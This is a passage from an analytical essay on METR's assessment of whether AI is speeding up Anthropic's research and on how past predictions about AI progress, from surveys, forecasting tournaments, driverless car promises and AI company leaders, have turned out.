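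This is why METR's estimate is so sensitive to assumptions. In its main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

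| Basis for the estimate | How much faster than before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR couldn't tell which was right.

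The index also leaves out a lot of what researchers do, because it can only include tasks that someone can score. A model can earn points for fixing a training program but not for noticing that the experiment wasn't worth running. So METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Models did worse on the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on two weeks later. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

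A company can also do well on an index by preparing for it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, warned that Anthropic might optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index compared with Epoch AI's.

### A steeper line or a single jump

An average growth rate can rise because progress has become permanently faster or because one unusually strong model arrived. In the second case, for example when a company trains a much larger model, its scores may jump and then go on rising at the old rate.

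Mythos could have been that model. *Over eight months of progress in two* cited leaked information that it belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and suggested that later models might fall back toward the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos still explains the data on publicly available models fairly well. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly after the jump, which makes that explanation much less likely. Adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model), to METR's 1.9.

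There may have been both a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data quite well. That would be a substantial acceleration, but well short of a doubling of the growth rate.

The ratio also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison, and Anthropic's threshold uses the company's best sustained period. On dprkay's reading of the chart, AECI has recently risen by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. METR mentioned that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If the company's best sustained period had reached 18 points a year, the recent rate would be only 1.6 times as fast.

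Another possible cause, unrelated to AI doing research, is the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about midway through METR's comparison period. So METR may partly be comparing a mix of both kinds of model with reasoning models alone.

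### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. AI alone would have brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times its old pace, and everything else alone would have brought it to about 1.2 times. Whether that meets the threshold depends on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only most of it.

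In the interviews published so far, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. They mostly described AI that helps people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

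*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is one of the most important findings, because a shortage of chips for experiments is the main reason to doubt that AI research can keep accelerating. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Google DeepMind had reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration of its own research from start to finish. The two companies may be in different positions, but the public can't compare the evidence.

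### Judging a conclusion without its evidence

Readers of the assessment are much like people hearing an expert describe sealed court documents. They have to ask how reliable the expert is and how differently someone else might have interpreted the same documents.

METR has a good record. In May it publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning even though it agreed with the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, its team also hadn't expected much acceleration, so the finding went against its expectations. But METR needs companies to keep giving it access, and a small team can miss things. METR's members didn't all agree on the main estimate. They also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so another team with the same access might have reached a different number.

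Secrecy also makes an auditor's confirmation of a company's claim weaker evidence, though not worthless. If an auditor confirms 10% of false claims, their confirmation can raise your estimate that a claim is true from 30% to 80%. If nobody can check the auditor's reasoning, mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed, and you might put that error rate at 30% instead. The same confirmation would then raise your estimate to only about 58%. These numbers are only illustrative.

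The redactions could also hide the strongest support for METR's view. Competitors would want details of how AI speeds up research, so Anthropic had more reason to remove them than to remove evidence that AI wasn't helping. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. He was sure that AI was making Anthropic's research faster, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

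Readers have to take some parts of the assessment on trust more than others. Every published estimate is above 1, although 1.1 could be noise, so it is reasonable to think that Anthropic's models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers. To accept that they are improving twice as fast, readers need some confidence in METR's main analysis over the alternatives. The 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks rest almost entirely on METR's word. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

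Anthropic could reduce that reliance without helping its competitors much. It could show a second group of auditors the same evidence and let them say whether they agree, or publish the redacted passages after a year, when most of the details would be out of date. Mowshowitz prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

### Why doubling progress might take a tenfold uplift

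If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates, in three steps, that it would have to have made them four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

**From overall progress to software progress.** AI improves because companies use more computing power in training and because researchers find ways to get more out of the same computing power, which is software progress. Cotra multiplies the two to get "effective compute". Suppose each used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. To grow twice as fast, it has to double four times a year. If computing power still supplies only one of those doublings, software has to supply the other three, so software progress must triple. If software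 had already been supplying two doublings a year, it would need to supply five, which is 2.5 times as many.

Cotra estimates a range of about 2.5 to 3 for this step, but widens it to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation assumes computing power kept growing at its old rate. It also assumes a point on AECI always represents about the same proportional increase in effective compute, which is hard to confirm because the index changes so much with assumptions about difficulty.

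**From software progress to labor.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their output of ideas won't double their discoveries. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

Software progress = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

The range is four to nine because, if computing power doesn't change, doubling progress takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much.

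The equal weights are a guess, and the required uplift depends heavily on them. If labor had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, it would be only about 2.7 to 4.8 times. With the weights reversed, it would be 10 to 39 times. Cobb–Douglas also assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. If experiments are a hard limit, no amount of labor would be enough, and a real doubling would have to come from another source, such as AI finding ways to run each experiment with fewer chips.

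**From doubling the pace to sustaining it.** New ideas also get harder to find as research advances. Suppose that at the old pace, improvements became twice as hard to find each year, and hiring and new chips doubled the research effort each year to match. At twice the pace, improvements become four times as hard to find each year, while hiring and chips still only double the effort. AI has to supply the remaining factor of two, and an additional factor of two the following year. Because Anthropic's progress has been faster for several months, Cotra thinks the uplift may now need to be about tenfold. This step assumes that difficulty rises with the amount of progress already made, and that the company can't hire much faster than before.

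The result also depends on accepting the starting figure. Using the same method for the first two steps, with labor and computing power equally important, METR's range of estimates gives very different answers:

| If AI makes overall progress | Software progress must be | Researchers' labor must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.15–1.2 times as fast | 1.3–1.4 times as productive |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6–1.8 times as fast | 2.6–3.2 times as productive |
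| 1.9 times as fast | 2.35–2.8 times as fast | 5.5–7.8 times as productive |
| 2.9 times as fast | 3.85–4.8 times as fast | 15–23 times as productive |

Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is more than having ten times as many employees, because people on large teams get in each other's way. It would be like each researcher being able to think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast.

Put that way, the conclusion is strong enough to make some readers doubt the premise. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered a similar claim about an earlier model and thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times as fast at everything. If that is still true, Cotra's formula implies that AI hasn't doubled Anthropic's progress, but if METR's estimate is right, it implies that the uplift is much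 larger than it looked. The formula can't show which is right, so a direct measurement of the uplift would help a lot.

### Feeling faster and being faster

In October, Anthropic's employees used emoji to vote in informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had multiplied their own working speed by about 12. Cotra says this lines up "surprisingly well" with her estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

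A few very large answers can pull an average far above what most people reported. If eight people report an uplift of four times and two report 44 times, the average is 12, although most of the group said four. Something similar may have happened with an earlier system card. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a description of that card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of two times but a mean of more than three.

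Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents had still more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

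That assumption matters. If code and everything else a researcher does count equally in a formula like Cotra's, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. If coding also counts for only a third of the work, output is multiplied by about 1.6.

The best reason to distrust self-reports comes from a randomized trial. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to a later update on this research (METR, 2026), but the developers believed AI had made them faster.

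AI tools have improved a lot since then, so METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to make developers faster. The table converts METR's results into speeds, where 1 means AI made no difference.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI | 95% range for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
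| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR thinks the later figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI had started to drop out of the study. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

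A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take five hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, so AI makes the developer about 1.4 times as fast. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the experiment, AI appears to make no difference.

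Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI now work this way, so timing each task may no longer be a suitable way to measure uplift for the people whose uplift matters most.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR again asked people for their own estimates. Respondents put the increase in their speed at a median of three times, but the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). The gap makes sense if AI lets people do many things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher who makes ten extra charts in an afternoon has worked very quickly, but may have hardly advanced the research.

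The same respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The two groups did different work, so both results could be correct, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about a figure of 12 from an emoji poll. The trials also don't show that Anthropic's uplift is small, since they tested older tools on developers outside the company.

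METR has considered several better designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments, assigned tasks, and having each person work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Anthropic could try the last of these with a few randomly chosen teams for a month, and have colleagues judge the results without knowing which teams had used AI. The company would lose some research time. But if AI really makes its staff 12 times as fast, a team without it would do less than a tenth of its usual work, and even a small experiment would almost certainly detect the difference.

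## How earlier predictions about AI have turned out

METR's audit could cover only what had already happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a forecast, and one way to judge it is by the base rate, or how often similar forecasts came true, but it is hard to decide which forecasts are similar. People who predicted human-level AI decades ahead have so far named dates that were too early, while people who predicted test scores a few years ahead often underestimated progress. AI company leaders have usually predicted dates that were too early, though lately only slightly, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

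### Human-level AI in twenty years

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years," of doing any work a person can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked whether this was typical. Among 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to Alan Turing, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted it was 15 to 25 years away.

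That pattern is suspicious because the 95 predictions come from different decades. Someone who said "20 years" in 1965 meant 1985, and someone who said it in 2005 meant 2025. If people were predicting a particular date, the number of years should shrink as that date approaches. Because it stays the same, it suggests that people say 20 years because it is a comfortable answer, soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that few people will remember who said it.

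Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then divided the predictions into four groups, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes the result. Researchers working on general AI were about as optimistic as futurists, and people outside the field were more pessimistic. Even after the correction, every group except the outsiders favored dates 10 to 25 years away, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

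None of these predictions has come true, but none could have before human-level AI arrived. If it arrives in 2035, a prediction of 2034 will have been wrong, as Simon's was, and until then no prediction can be shown to have been too late. The record therefore shows that confident people have been wrong by decades, but it can't show whether today's predictions are too early or too late.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined five famous predictions, including those made for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field. They recommended attaching much more uncertainty to predictions of every kind.

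### How the survey dates moved

Surveys avoid one weakness of the old predictions by also including researchers who would never have made a public forecast. The best known are those of AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helps run. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when two things will be possible. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", means the same for every occupation. The table shows when the combined answers reach a 50% chance of each, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

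| Survey | Participants | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the roughly 16 months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT came out. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Since the median moved 13 years after one eventful year, it might easily move that much again, in either direction.

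The gap of about 70 years between the last two columns is stranger, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. One possible reason is that people answering the question about occupations had just thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which existing job would be among the last to be automated.

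A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, some participants gave the year by which they thought there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning such answers into a single date also requires choosing how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

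*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues checked who had replied to their 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But similar response rates don't rule out the possibility that people who choose to work on AI are optimistic about it.

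It's too early to judge the survey's main forecasts, but AI has already reached some of the smaller milestones. In the newest round, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. AI did it in less than two years, about 28 years earlier than they predicted.

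That is the worst miss, and it isn't typical. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. By then AI could write high school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds well. In AI Impacts' later surveys, participants were more pessimistic than in 2016 about 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. AI experts as a group have therefore been too optimistic about some narrow tasks and far too pessimistic about the hardest mathematics.

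### Test scores a few years ahead

Forecasts about test results are easier to score because they have a date, a number and often an official result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The participants included experts in the subjects and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

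One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A single surprise might be bad luck, but AI also beat expectations on three other tests. Averaged over all four, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

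The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

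People who follow AI closely did better when predicting one year ahead. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and X, predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
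| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

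The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 looks almost perfect, but probably only because some people answered after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), AI had already passed the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement by the end of 2024.

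The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts, which started in June 2025, did worse on the same benchmark, although the experts take their work seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and that participants wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Todd, who is on the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and says this was higher than most predictions. AI reached 40% a year before that, and 94% by September 2026.

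The panel also underestimated progress on harder measures of software work. Most members expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panel members correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

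Todd blames part of his error on expecting scores to rise by a fixed amount, when low scores on a new test tend to multiply. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every three months reaches 32% in a year. Someone who sees it go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points each quarter will forecast 10%.

Forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks in an earlier tournament, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. The tournament, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, offered cash prizes for accuracy.

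Even the people known for expecting extremely fast progress weren't far off. "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown at 0.66 to 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the comparison used the original graph, which contained an error, or a corrected one. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd puts overall progress since the scenario's publication at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed.

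Neither study is evidence that the people who did best on these questions are the ones to trust about the 2030s. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. Someone can correctly predict next year's FrontierMath score without knowing how much a perfect score would matter.

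### The record of driverless cars

Companies' promises are a third kind of prediction. Companies know more than outsiders and can work to make their forecasts come true, but they also benefit if people believe them. Driverless cars are a good comparison because companies made many promises about them with specific deadlines, most of which passed years ago.

- In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars.
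- In August 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars with no steering wheel, carrying paying passengers, by 2021.
- In September 2016 John Zimmer, Lyft's president, said self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.
- In November 2017 General Motors said it would launch a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019.
- In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

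All five predictions were wrong, though Brin's came closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides with no one in the driver's seat in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. The company building Ford's self-driving system closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024. Tesla began carrying passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin, each with an employee on board.

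By 2025 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, so it was also a mistake to conclude in 2021 that the technology didn't work. The promises were wrong about when and how widely the cars would work, but much less wrong about whether they could work at all.

Part of the reason is that a driverless car has to handle nearly everything that happens on a road. A system that handles 99% of trips can look excellent in a video and still be useless as a taxi. Failed attempts matter much less in mathematics, because one correct proof is enough. The history of driverless cars is therefore a better guide to promises that AI will do someone's whole job than to promises that it will discover something.

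### What AI company leaders predicted

Two public lists score predictions about AI. *2025 in AI predictions*, by the blogger jessicata, collects dozens of statements by executives, researchers and people on X, and grades the 11 that were about 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of "the loudest public predictions". By September 4, it had graded five of them, one as a hit and four as misses.

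The table below has 11 dated statements from leaders of five AI companies. Two cannot be scored yet. One is a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The other comes from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which also contains a forecast for 2026.

| Speaker and date | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Who judged it | Score |
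|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Not reached | AI Forecast Ledger; jessicata ("mostly false") | Miss |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Companies used agents, mostly for coding | AI Forecast Ledger | Miss |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Open | Nobody yet | Not counted |
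| Amodei, March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months", AI writing "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Not reached in time | AI Forecast Ledger; jessicata | Miss |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | AI writing "most of the code" for Meta's coding agents in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Likely, judging by other companies | Listed by jessicata without a verdict | Vague |
| Musk, June 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not reached, with under four weeks left | Epoch AI's November tests of office work point to a miss | Miss |
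| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | Unit distance proof in May | The mathematicians who checked the proof | Hit |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | AI acting over "infinitely long time horizons" by "the end of next year" | End of 2026 | Agents can work for days | Listed by jessicata without a verdict | Vague |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" to have "an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Declared on time | OpenAI | Vague |
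| OpenAI, November 2025 | In 2026, AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | AI made larger ones | The mathematicians who checked them | Hit |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "More significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond" | From 2028 | Arguably met early | Nobody yet | Not counted |

Several of these verdicts depend on how you read the prediction. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or whether he was counting lines, and commenters on jessicata's post argued about both. One thought a line count was the natural reading, and another linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic. The forecast would have looked much better a year later, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by August 2026.

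This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Under strict scoring, Amodei's forecast counts the same as one that never comes true, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone planning for what he predicted.

Altman's forecast of an AI intern is vague because OpenAI published its definition on the day it declared success. Suleyman's forecast is worse, since no test could confirm that an agent works over infinitely long periods. The deadline for Musk's second forecast is still slightly ahead, but I count it as a miss because no company has a system that comes close to beating every person at everything.

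The two predictions that came true also understated what AI would do in 2026. OpenAI expected "very small" discoveries that year and more significant ones in 2028 or later, but AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture within seven months. OpenAI underestimated the size of the discoveries, just as the expert panels had underestimated AI's progress. This is surprising because OpenAI had early access to its own models and strong reasons to sound optimistic.

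### A hit rate from nine cases

With so few cases, dividing the hits by the total can give silly answers. If a company has made one prediction and it failed, its hit rate is 0%, but nobody should conclude that its next prediction is certain to fail. Laplace's rule corrects for this:

Estimated hit rate = (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule comes from assuming, before you look at any cases, that every hit rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With no cases it gives 50%. After one failure it gives 33%, and after ten it gives about 8%. For the five driverless car promises, which had no hits, it gives 14%.

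The company table has nine cases that count, with two hits, four misses and three vague ones.

| How to treat the table | Hits | Cases | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague cases are misses | 2 | 9 | 27% |
| Leave vague cases out | 2 | 6 | 38% |
| Vague cases are hits | 5 | 9 | 55% |

Changing three verdicts doubles the estimate, so the same nine statements can make AI companies look unreliable (27%) or right more often than not (55%). I would accept Zuckerberg's forecast and Altman's forecast about an intern and reject Suleyman's, which gives four hits and an estimate of 45%.

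The uncertainty is even larger than the table suggests. With two hits in nine, Laplace's assumption gives a 95% range for the underlying hit rate of 7% to 56%. With five in nine, the range is 26% to 81%. These ranges assume the cases are independent, but they aren't. Altman's forecast of novel insights and OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries came from the same company five months apart, and the same proof would settle both. Musk made nearly the same prediction twice. Counting each pair once leaves seven cases, and the estimate then runs from 22% to 56%.

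The same problem affects the "State of AI Report", an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich that makes predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives its latest results as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Laplace's rule gives an estimated hit rate of 25% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. But when a prediction has several conditions, the report sensibly grades every condition instead of choosing the easiest.

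### Which predictions get counted

When people compile lists of predictions, their choice of which to include can matter more than how they grade them. As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect AI to be impressive soon. An executive who expects next year to resemble this one seldom says so on stage, and nobody would record the prediction if they did. A list of the most striking forecasts will therefore make the industry look less accurate than it is.

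Suppose a company's leaders make 80 cautious forecasts and 20 bold ones. If 70 of the cautious forecasts and 4 of the bold ones come true, the leaders are right 74% of the time, but someone who collects only the bold forecasts will find that 20% came true.

Deadlines can distort the results in the other direction, because a forecast can come true early but can't be counted as a failure until its deadline. The table therefore leaves out OpenAI's forecast for 2028. Counting it as an early success would raise the strictest estimate from 27% to 33%, while forecasts with the same deadline that are going badly would stay off the list for two more years.

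The results also depend on whose forecasts are included in the table. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year. Todd calls him one of the few people to predict what happened in mathematics, and notes that Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt isn't in the table because he no longer ran an AI company. Including former leaders would have added another hit.

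Graders can also score a slightly different prediction from the one that was made. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger scores this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton's advice was bad, but his forecast was about how well AI would read scans, and the number of radiologists is weak evidence about that.

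The ledger's only hit, by contrast, gives Yudkowsky too much credit for predicting the olympiad gold medal. In a public disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer and deserves credit for that, but giving an event a 16% chance isn't quite predicting it.

### Scoring the size of the error

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how wrong a forecast was. In 2024 a forecaster named Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so jessicata scored this as false. OpenAI announced such a solution, by a different model, about nine months after the deadline. The median forecast of researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 2054. A median doesn't commit to a date, so theirs can't be marked false in the same way, but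 McLau's forecast would have been far more useful to a mathematician choosing a career.

Measured this way, the company leaders' errors look very different from the expert panels'. Amodei's forecast about code probably came true about a year late, while the surveyed researchers were off by decades on mathematics. But company leaders can also miss by much more than a year. Musk predicted a million robotaxis for 2020, and Tesla needed more than four extra years to put even a few on the road.

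The companies' accuracy varied with what they predicted. Both settled forecasts about discovery came true. The four clear misses were about AI being smarter than any person (twice), joining the workforce, and writing nearly all code. Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that another forecast like the first group would come true, and 17% for one like the second. Those samples are tiny, and I chose the groups after seeing the results, which makes almost any pattern look stronger than it is. But the expert panels' record has a similar split. They underestimated what AI could do on tests with clear answers and were right to expect little change in employment.

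However, even forecasters who expected very rapid progress underestimated how much customers would spend on AI. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, and Epoch AI suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than people on either side of the debate predicted. But companies can pay for tools that help their staff without replacing them, so high revenue is compatible with the failed forecasts about agents.

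OpenAI's goal for March 2028 partly resembles both groups. Some parts of AI research produce a score, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI on scored work. But an automated researcher would also have to do most of a person's job with little help, and leaders who promised that kind of AI by a particular date have usually been late. Before looking at anything specific to OpenAI, I would start with a 17% to 75% chance that the goal will be met on time, and I would be more confident that it will be met eventually.

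## Forecasts of the time remaining

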